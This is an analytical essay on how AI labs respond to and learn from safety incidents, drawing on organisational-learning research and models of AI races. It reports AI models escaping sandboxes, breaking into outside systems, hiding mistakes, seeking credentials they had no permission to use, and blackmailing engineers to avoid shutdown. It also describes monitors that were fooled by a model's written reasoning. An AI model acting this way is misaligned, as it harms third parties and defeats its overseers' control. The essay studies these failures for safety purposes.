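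In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that knowledge from failure decayed more slowly. This is somewhat encouraging for AI labs, because it suggests that lessons from a bad incident outlast those from routine releases. Liu and Triantis cite similar research on airlines and coal mines, where more severe accidents led to more learning.

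Researchers have to distinguish learning from luck after a failure. If a rocket has a steady 10 per cent chance of failing, the launch after a failure will succeed nine times out of ten even if nobody learns anything, so an improvement right after an accident is weak evidence of learning. Researchers need data on many launches by many organisations, and they need to check whether improvement depends on how many failures each organisation has had and how long ago.

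Rocket launches suit this kind of study because everybody can see whether the rocket reached orbit. A frontier lab can have a serious incident without knowing it, and the incident adds nothing to attention until someone notices, however much harm it has done. The drug and rocket studies therefore support the direction of the effects in Liu and Triantis's model, but they don't establish how quickly those effects would occur at an AI lab.

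### What OpenAI and Anthropic did after their incidents

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post that its author describes as written furiously in an afternoon, blames OpenAI for training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when its usual tests looked good. The rollback only restored the previous version, which the post links to delusions and suicides among users. OpenAI faces lawsuits over similar allegations.

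A second cycle began in 2026, when unwanted behaviour led OpenAI to pause internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. Before restoring access, staff replayed earlier failures with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. On 20 July OpenAI reported seeing no serious breach of the safeguards since.

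The next day OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

The two announcements were consistent, because the new safeguards covered staff use of one model, while the breakout happened in a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later acknowledged that monitoring had concentrated on internal use and frontier training runs, and had not covered every job in which a model used tools. OpenAI had applied the lesson of the earlier incident mainly to the part of the company where that incident happened.

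OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident in stages. It immediately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and it extended monitoring to every Astra job that used tools. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Staff gave safety and alignment research priority as they moved work to the more secure systems.

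The August announcement also set a rule for pausing a job. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert was top priority and staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the job. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same rule and identifies the monitoring's partial reliance on the model's written reasoning as a weakness. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning isn't always an accurate account of what the model is doing.

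On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or posted files on the public internet. The earliest dated from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, also report a new disclosure procedure, under which any employee can flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer.

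Four days later, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule only a month before. The rule was clear, but the company had not made sure that a job would actually stop.

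This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and it did not let the model involved resume training. It said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. On 18 November OpenAI published new safety rules. Models now train without internet access, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops the job. Engineers addressed what went wrong on 20 September by designing the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down.

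Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic responded by halting all its hacking tests and starting to search their records. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the oldest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

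In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, after weeks of further work, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic took two days to halt the tests and about seven weeks to publish a better explanation, which fits Liu and Triantis's assumption that knowledge builds more slowly than attention.

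Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, strengthened its monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models. In a simulation based on one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results outside a simulation. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

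The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says the incidents led to a temporary halt in AI training. But that summary is software-generated, and Anthropic's July report mentions only a halt to hacking tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Any halt in training was probably short or limited.

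The searches at both labs found incidents from months earlier. A rise in reported incidents after July 2026 may therefore be due to the searches, and a fall in 2027 could mean people have stopped looking.

### Pauses, rules and budgets

A pause is the most visible response to an incident and the one that ends soonest. The pause OpenAI announced in August lasted two weeks. A pause limits exposure and gives staff time to find and fix weaknesses, but once it ends, the only remaining benefit is whatever they fixed. A rule or piece of equipment can last much longer if someone maintains it.

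| Response | What keeps it going | What would show it fading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | Managers' judgement that they need more evidence | The run starts with less evidence than OpenAI said it wanted |
| Training without internet access | Network design and a company rule | A growing list of exceptions |
| A central system for stopping jobs | Maintenance and practice | Slower stops in drills, or jobs that the system doesn't cover |
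| Wider monitoring | Computing power and staff time | Fewer jobs covered, or fewer planted violations caught |
| OpenAI's disclosure deadlines | A voluntary promise | Later reports with less detail |
| Anthropic's requirements for test partners | Contracts and checks | Partners start work before Anthropic has checked them |

Physical and automatic controls should fade most slowly, because they don't depend on anyone remembering the incident. If engineers disconnect a training system from the internet, it stays disconnected until somebody reconnects it. Liu and Triantis's model doesn't include this kind of lasting protection, since all the knowledge in it can be lost. If half of the knowledge in the simplified table became permanent when it peaked, about 18 points would remain however long the lab went without another incident.

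Authority to stop a job is harder to classify. A written rule that staff may halt a training run takes almost no effort to keep, but people can become reluctant to use it. If an engineer stops an expensive run three times for false alarms, staff may discuss the fourth alarm for longer before deciding whether to stop. OpenAI's August rule guards against this by making a pause the expected outcome unless staff can show that the alarm is false. The company could weaken that protection without changing the rule's wording, by accepting weaker evidence that an alarm is false.

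Budgets are the most exposed to pressure because a lab has to pay for them again every month. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored jobs use to run their models. If a lab has a fixed amount of computing power for such jobs, then for every 100 units of work it must set aside 20 for monitoring:

20 ÷ 120 = 17 per cent of the total

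Over a year, that is the same as stopping the monitored work for 61 days, more than four times as long as the two-week pause. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the company bears the cost and would benefit directly from reducing it.

Sam Altman has said OpenAI "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring, in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Without a figure, outsiders won't be able to tell next year whether OpenAI has shifted that compute back.

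A control can also last without addressing the underlying problem. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision in September to hold back a new model, but warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Barez wants evidence that the improvement holds in other situations, and independent oversight of such decisions.

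### How to recognise forgetting

It is too soon to see much forgetting. If attention at OpenAI peaked on 20 September 2026 and has been fading with a time constant of 12 months, 81 per cent would remain in early December. Outsiders could not detect a decline that small, and further disclosures since September have probably raised attention again. A fair test of whether attention fades would need at least a year without a serious incident.

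Some changes in safety effort are ambiguous. OpenAI made the first safeguards on its long-running model deliberately strict, and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less often. It says it did this without weakening them. That may be true, since a monitor can be improved to raise fewer false alarms without missing more real problems. But a company that was slowly lowering its standards would describe the change in the same way. Similarly, the cost of monitoring could fall from 20 to 10 per cent because engineers had made it more efficient or because the company was monitoring less.

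OpenAI could settle the question by repeating its replay test every few months, running the old failures through its current safeguards and publishing the share they catch. If interruptions or costs fall, a steady share means the company has become more efficient, while a falling share means it is giving up protection. The test would need new cases from time to time, because engineers could tune the monitoring to the old ones.

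Drills would give similar evidence about stopping a job. OpenAI could stage a harmless violation without warning the staff on duty, then measure the whole time from the violation to the halt, since nearly all of the delay on 20 September came before anyone stopped the job by hand.

Exceptions to safety rules may be the earliest sign that safety effort is fading. NASA kept its rules for the shuttle but issued thousands of waivers from them. Similarly, each researcher who asks for an exception to offline training, for example because an experiment needs a website, may have a good reason, but many such exceptions together can weaken the rule. If a lab published the number of exceptions in force each quarter, outsiders could see this happening well before an incident revealed it.

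### Whether incidents or better models drove the changes

Labs might have tightened their safeguards in 2026 even if nothing had gone wrong, because their models were becoming much better at hacking. In that case, the incidents determined when labs made some announcements but weren't the main reason for the tighter safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical threshold, so Astra's abilities would have triggered stricter controls in any case. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face incident, the company was already planning as though its new models could pose a "High" risk. It was adding layers of safeguards and setting up a council of outside security specialists. New laws were also having an effect by May 2026, when OpenAI published a document linking its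 practices to Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

In its August announcement, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as separate reasons for slowing down. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because controls were insufficient and capabilities had grown faster than the company expected.

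The timing of the emergency measures suggests that the incidents prompted them. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research jobs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra. Anthropic halted its hacking tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its models had not become more dangerous in those two days, but its staff now had a reason to look for problems. The later rules also suggest this, since OpenAI built a more reliable way to stop jobs after its automatic shutdown had failed.

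Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If so, the labs could have adopted those controls earlier, but growing capability alone had not been enough to make them do so. However, experts often judge accidents preventable in hindsight, and it isn't clear how many would have named the right control in advance.

The stricter treatment of Astra was probably due more to its capabilities than to the incidents, while the pauses and the new stopping system were probably due more to the incidents. The two causes are hard to separate because more capable models cause more serious incidents. In 2026, a lab that tightened its rules after each incident would have behaved much like one that tightened them with each new model.

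Suppose a lab released several more capable models in 2027 and had no serious incident. If capability drives safety effort, the lab's monitoring should expand with each model. If incidents drive it, monitoring should shrink as a share of the lab's computing power, and exceptions should become more common, even though the models had become more dangerous.

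## Why safety fixes can fail to lower the incident rate

Tighter safeguards don't always lead to fewer incidents. A fix may stop one kind of failure but leave its cause in place to produce others. Strict rules can make staff less willing to report problems, and people may push a system harder when it seems safer. These forms of policy resistance may cancel some or all of a fix's benefit, or occasionally make things worse than before.

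### Fixing the symptom

Marais and Leveson give the example of an aircraft whose rudder fails because of poor maintenance. The airline writes better procedures for maintaining rudders, and rudders stop failing. Managers then feel less need to ask why the maintenance was poor. If it was poor because they had been pressing mechanics to work faster, some other part will probably fail next, and the airline will write another procedure.

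Suppose a single flaw in how a lab trains its models causes ten kinds of failure, each of which happens twice a year. Blocking one kind reduces incidents from 20 to 18 a year, even though a test for that kind would show that the fix worked completely.

Nuclear plants investigate their problems more thoroughly than most workplaces, but they often settle for quick fixes too. Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph (2002), in *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries*, studied 27 investigation teams at three plants by questioning team members and the managers who received their reports, and by assessing each report's analysis and recommendations. Team members rated their reports more highly when they had found lessons for the whole plant or identified safeguards that had failed, while managers gave higher ratings to reports with strong corrective actions. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Organizational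 Learning in Nuclear Power Plants*, the journal version of the study, adds that teams with members from more departments produced deeper analyses, and that teams that included a manager or supervisor more easily reached an understanding with the managers who commissioned them.

*Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) reports that investigators wanted to look for underlying causes, while managers wanted recommendations that would fix the problem and restore control. Managers tended to wait for a draft report instead of working with the team, and then sometimes bargained over the wording, weakened a recommendation or refused it because of its cost. The study measured what people thought of the reports, not how many accidents followed, so it helps explain why plants prefer quick fixes but doesn't show how much harm those fixes do.

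*Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002) contrasts two investigations. One followed an accident at a nuclear plant, where a man climbed onto a shed roof to change light bulbs and fell ten feet when a panel gave way. The investigators suspected a local habit of taking risks, but they attributed the accident to a failure to follow the safety manual. They recommended more detailed guidelines, a full-time safety officer and counselling for the employees involved.

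Investigators traced a $16 million fire at a petrochemical plant to two earlier changes, rather than blaming the operators for running a heater in a way that avoided its temperature alarms. Operators had changed how they fired the heater to increase production, and maintenance staff had adopted a new cleaning method without checking that it worked. Together, the changes had moved the hottest part of a tube away from its temperature sensor. The plant responded with a formal process for considering side effects before anyone changed how the plant operated. Six months later, one team member said that people took the process seriously, and another called it "just a lot of talk".

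*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares narrow and broad fixes for a problem found in earlier tests. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer who planned to shut them down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced its misbehaviour rate on the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the model also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on these scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

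The researchers next trained the model on conversations in which it gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These differ greatly from the tests, in which the model itself faces the dilemma. Yet this training matched the best earlier result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. In other experiments, using documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) together with stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

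Kutasov and colleagues think the problem arose because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without the tools that agents use. Training on test cases did not fix the problem and made it harder to detect, since the model could now pass the test that had revealed it. Anthropic used such cases to train two released models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost stopped blackmailing people in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

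These results support half of Marais and Leveson's argument. The narrow fix left the cause in place, but the researchers kept looking for that cause because results on a separate audit hadn't improved. A lab that relied on a single test would have had less reason to continue. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even the broader training has been shown to work only on the kinds of failure that Anthropic's tests and audits cover.

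### Stricter rules and hidden problems

Managers who see repeated breakdowns often write more detailed procedures and supervise workers more closely. Marais and Leveson accept that this can reduce errors in a particular task, but workers may take it as a sign of distrust. Some lose interest, some follow a procedure even when they can see it is wrong, and the most skilled may leave for better jobs. More equipment then breaks down, so managers write more procedures. Discipline can have a similar effect if people start hiding problems, as pilots seem to have done when they lost immunity for reporting near-collisions.

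Carroll and colleagues describe a severe loss of trust at the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, where employees who raised safety concerns faced harassment and intimidation. In October 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the station to stay closed until it could demonstrate a "safety conscious work environment". Managers had already heard about every problem that the regulators identified. Bruce Kenyon, who had just taken over the company's nuclear business, set up an employee panel that reported directly to him. When the head of the employee concerns programme showed that the station had wrongly dismissed two contractors, Kenyon reversed the decision. A vice-president who had doubted that anyone would harass a colleague for raising a safety concern called the episode "a watershed for me".

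Millstone is good evidence that intimidation silences people, but weaker evidence that strict rules do. Some workplaces need to follow their rules more strictly. The man who fell from the shed roof would probably have avoided serious injury if he had worn the harness that existing rules required.

Extra safeguards can also lead engineers to check a system less carefully. Marais and Leveson describe a US Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup valve. An operator sent a command to open the first valve and an indicator light came on, but the light showed only that the valve had power, and the valve stayed shut. The operator therefore didn't open the backup, and there was an explosion. The engineers had trusted the backup so much that they never examined the wiring. Carroll mentions a similar indicator at Three Mile Island, which showed the position of a valve's switch but not of the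 valve itself. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident had much the same flaw, because it relied on the model's written account of its situation.

The evidence on procedures and discipline comes from power stations, factories and aviation, so it doesn't settle whether the same loop operates in AI labs. It plausibly could, because skilled researchers can change employers easily and may know how to get around a rule that slows their experiments. A lab could look for hidden problems by comparing staff reports with what its automatic monitoring finds. If staff reports fell after the lab punished an engineer over an incident, but monitoring found as many problems as before, fear would be a likely explanation. OpenAI's new procedure for flagging suspected incidents should make employees less likely to stay silent.

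### Safer brakes and bolder drivers

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer. Researchers have looked for it in drivers with anti-lock brakes, which keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested a prediction of risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept. If the theory is right, anti-lock brakes won't reduce accidents in the long run, because drivers will become less careful.

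Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had different types of crashes but similar crash rates overall, even though the brakes had performed well on test tracks and an analysis of past crashes had predicted that they could prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes in Germany.

The result fits the theory but doesn't prove it. If each group had, say, 300 crashes, chance alone would typically shift the comparison between them by about 8 per cent, enough to hide much of the expected benefit. To look directly for bolder driving, NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lent six cars with recording instruments to drivers for two months at a time, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The type of brakes had no significant effect on speed, following distance, steering, lane changes or overtaking. But a month may be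 too short for habits to change, and people who know they are being recorded may drive more carefully.

Accidents can also rise for reasons other than drivers taking more risks. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older people who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that many drivers can't get the full benefit of the brakes, possibly because of differences in physical strength. In American crash records, cars with anti-lock brakes had 9 per cent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road, but 13 per cent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and 6 per cent fewer nonfatal crashes. The brakes evidently prevented some crashes, and compensation is only one possible explanation for the increase in others.

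AI labs sometimes openly trade safety gains for more use of their models. OpenAI did so when it restored staff access to its long-running model after adding safeguards. That was reasonable, since one purpose of a safeguard is to let people use the model. But if staff leave twice as many agents running overnight because monitoring has improved, the incident rate per agent has to halve just to keep the total number of incidents steady. To measure this effect, outsiders would need to know how many hours agents worked unattended before and after a lab added each safeguard.

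Safety research can also make models more powerful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that a researcher may improve a model's score on a safety measure by making the whole model more capable, and recommends that safety researchers report both effects. *AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme argument, using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. Similarly, if a serious AI failure were certain, and more powerful systems failed more disastrously, a safeguard that only postponed the first failure would do harm. The argument is weak because it assumes the fall is certain, and if chalk gives the climber a decent chance of reaching the top, she may well be right to use it.

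### Safety technology in a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models risk compensation between two states racing to use a dangerous new technology. Each state learns more over time. At every stage it can wait, use a modest version that it understands well, or use a more powerful version. The powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

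Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger from a state that already uses it, but may lead another state to switch to it from the modest version. In a simplified example, the modest version has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Moderate rivals will use the powerful version if its risk is no more than 15 per cent, while bitter enemies will accept up to 25 per cent.

| Risk of the powerful version | Risk that moderate rivals take | Risk that bitter enemies take |
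|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% (modest version) | 20% (powerful version) |
| 12% | 12% (powerful version) | 12% (powerful version) |
| 1% | 1% (powerful version) | 1% (powerful version) |

Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 20 to 12 per cent makes bitter enemies safer but multiplies the risk from moderate rivals by six. Moderate rivals end up safer than they started only if the powerful version's risk falls below 2 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find more generally that safety advances reliably reduce total risk only when the technology is already safe enough, and that they start to help sooner when enmity is high. Even so, enmity in their model either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged.

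Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a similar race in which each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and safety costs performance:

performance = capability − safety

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × performance of 1) ÷ (e^(m × performance of 1) + e^(m × performance of 2))

Here m is decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead wins the race. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − η, where η measures enmity. More safety makes a state's victory more valuable but less likely. If two states know that they are equally capable, these effects balance when

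safety = 2 ÷ (m × η)

up to the maximum of 1. With η at 1 and m at 4, both states choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With m at 8, the chance is 75 per cent.

In small variations of this model, the effect of new safety technology depends on what it improves. Suppose m is 4 and a discovery makes every version 20 percentage points safer without reducing performance. Each state then cuts its own safety effort from 0.5 to 0.3 to gain performance, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. The discovery would reduce the risk only if it added more than 50 points, because the states would then have no safety effort left to cut. Suppose instead that a discovery halves the performance a state loses for each unit of safety. Both states then choose twice as much safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero.

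*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends improving the performance of safe designs and measuring how much performance they still lose on realistic tasks, for example by comparing models that reason in readable language with models that don't.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that information about a rival's capabilities can help or harm safety. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, but cut safety to win when they discover they are close. Overall, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, except when the race is highly decisive.

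These results may not carry over directly to labs, because governments may be more hostile to one another than companies are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which the competitors are two firms. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but they don't race if it is high. A fix that made racing less dangerous could therefore remove a reason to hold back. Labs also have to guess how much a safeguard helps, and a lab that overestimates the benefit may move to a more dangerous AI model that it would have avoided had it known the true risk.

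### When fixes work

In commercial aviation, safety improvements have been far too large for extra flying to cancel out. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, so people would have to fly 81 times as many miles to bring total deaths back to their 1970 level. Airlines have used some of the improvement to do more, such as landing in fog that would once have closed an airport, but most of it has reduced deaths.

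Aircraft changed slowly, so a repair could stay useful for decades. Frontier labs replace their models within months, and a fix to one model's behaviour may not carry over to the next. Fixes to the surrounding system, such as cutting off internet access during training, can protect against several generations of models.

In very safe industries, the same safety measures can eventually stop helping. Marais and Leveson cite research suggesting that, in systems with fewer than one disaster per ten million events, eliminating still more small errors can make people less alert. Frontier labs had too many incidents in 2026 for this to be a pressing concern.

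A lab can limit risk compensation by deciding in advance how much extra use a safeguard will justify. If it expects the safeguard to halve incidents per hour of unattended work, it could cap growth in those hours at 50 per cent. Total incidents should then fall by at least a quarter. If they don't, the lab should check whether the safeguard is weaker than expected, whether staff are giving agents riskier work, or whether the lab is detecting a larger share of incidents.

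## How rival labs change one another's safety choices

A lab that limits its agents' hours gives up some speed, and its rivals may not do the same. Whether competition makes everyone less safe depends largely on who bears the harm when something goes wrong and how much a lab gains by finishing first.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under much the same rules as the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, except that luck doesn't affect who wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A team's own success is again worth 1 to it, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity.

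Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety S, the other team can win only by choosing a level below S − Δ. Winning like that is worth less than S − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × S. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

S − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × S, which means S ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4.

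Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have to guess. If there are n teams and every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, each team chooses

safety = 1 ÷ (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies choose 0.5, and five choose 0.2. Knowing more makes the two enemies less safe. The average lead between them is one-third, so if they learn their capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

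Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams, more enmity between them and more information can each increase the danger. The result about information depends on the assumption that the strongest team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model allowed for luck, found that openness is usually safer.

### When safety is best for both labs but still loses

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a many-round race between two labs. A lab that skips safety precautions moves s times as fast as one that follows them, but has a probability p of a disaster that destroys its winnings. The first to finish takes a large prize, and labs that finish together share it.

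Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so a lab that finishes 1.5 times as fast earns 1.5 times as much per round. If the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe winner, s is 1.5 and p is 50 per cent, a lab can expect to earn:

| | If its rival is safe | If its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| By being safe | 50 | 0 |
| By being unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

Each lab earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But when both are unsafe, each earns 37.5, less than the 50 each would earn if both were safe.

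For other values of s and p, two safe labs still earn 50 each, and two unsafe labs earn 50 × s × (1 − p) each. Safety is therefore better for both when

s × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s

Han and colleagues also ask which behaviour spreads when labs copy whoever is doing well. In a large population, it is the one that earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding across each row of the table, safety spreads when

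50 + 0 > s × (1 − p) × (100 + 50), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When the risk p lies between the two thresholds, both labs would do best if both took precautions, but they skip them. If skipping precautions makes a lab 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), that range runs from 33 to 78 per cent. If it made a lab three times as fast, the range would run from 67 to 89 per cent, so labs would accept much greater danger.

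Below the lower threshold, both labs do better by skipping precautions, but only because the model leaves out harm to everyone else. *To regulate or not* (2019), which presents the original version of the model, describes the risk as one that only the unsafe player bears.

Within the range, the labs' problem changes at p = 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67 per cent when s is 1.5. Above that point, a lab would rather be safe if it knew its rival would be too, so outside inspectors could solve the problem by providing that assurance. Below it, a lab would gain by cheating even if it fully trusted its rival to be safe, so inspectors wouldn't be enough unless cheating also became less rewarding.

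Han and colleagues found that it doesn't help for a lab to start out safe and then copy its rival's last move, although this strategy can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. The copying lab always responds a round late, and the prize goes to whichever lab finishes first. Punishment can work better. If a safe lab could halt an unsafe rival by halting itself as well, safety would spread throughout the problem range. Milder punishments include reporting a rival's misconduct or refusing to share knowledge with it. But punishment can hold back useful work when the risk is low, whereas rewarding safe labs does not.

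*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which each lab gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk it adds. In an illustrative simulation, three racing labs get through a "takeoff" period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. One lab's restraint doesn't slow the race, because its rivals still gain as much from speeding up. If all labs published their capability research at once, however, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. By contrast, openness is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams learn who is ahead.

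*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a frightening incident won't end a race between labs unless it changes what the labs stand to gain or lose. If coming second is worth almost nothing, slowing down remains unattractive. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may even speed up, because finishing first seems more urgent after an incident. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that incidents can slow a lab for some weeks, but not whether such pauses change a race that lasts years.

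### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to compete in a simplified AI race. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which advanced them by one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The data imply that races lasted about nine and a half rounds on average.

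Choosing unsafe development also raised a participant's own risk of a setback, which applied only if they won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had made that choice, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who chose unsafe development half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose unsafe development less often under a higher cap, but those with caps of 60 and 90 per cent chose it about equally often. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but the attitudes did not.

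At the experiment's speed advantage of 1.5, Han and colleagues' formulas put a 60 per cent risk inside the range where safety loses and a 90 per cent risk above it. The experiment's rules differ somewhat from the model's, but people evidently didn't respond to the difference in risk as the formulas would suggest.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest was that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. The odds rose by 80 to 90 per cent, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. An unsafe choice in the first round also predicted more unsafe choices later, though less reliably.

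The evidence that falling behind led people to make less safe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step ahead cut a participant's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). When a participant had just made an unsafe choice, adding the paper's coefficients together implies that each step ahead instead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about a fifth.

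These patterns all come from analyses that the researchers chose after their original hypotheses failed, so another experiment should test them. A participant's choices also influenced the opponent's, which makes it harder to tell who was responding to whom. The researchers' follow-up model broadly matches the differences between groups, but it fits best when players choose with a lot of randomness.

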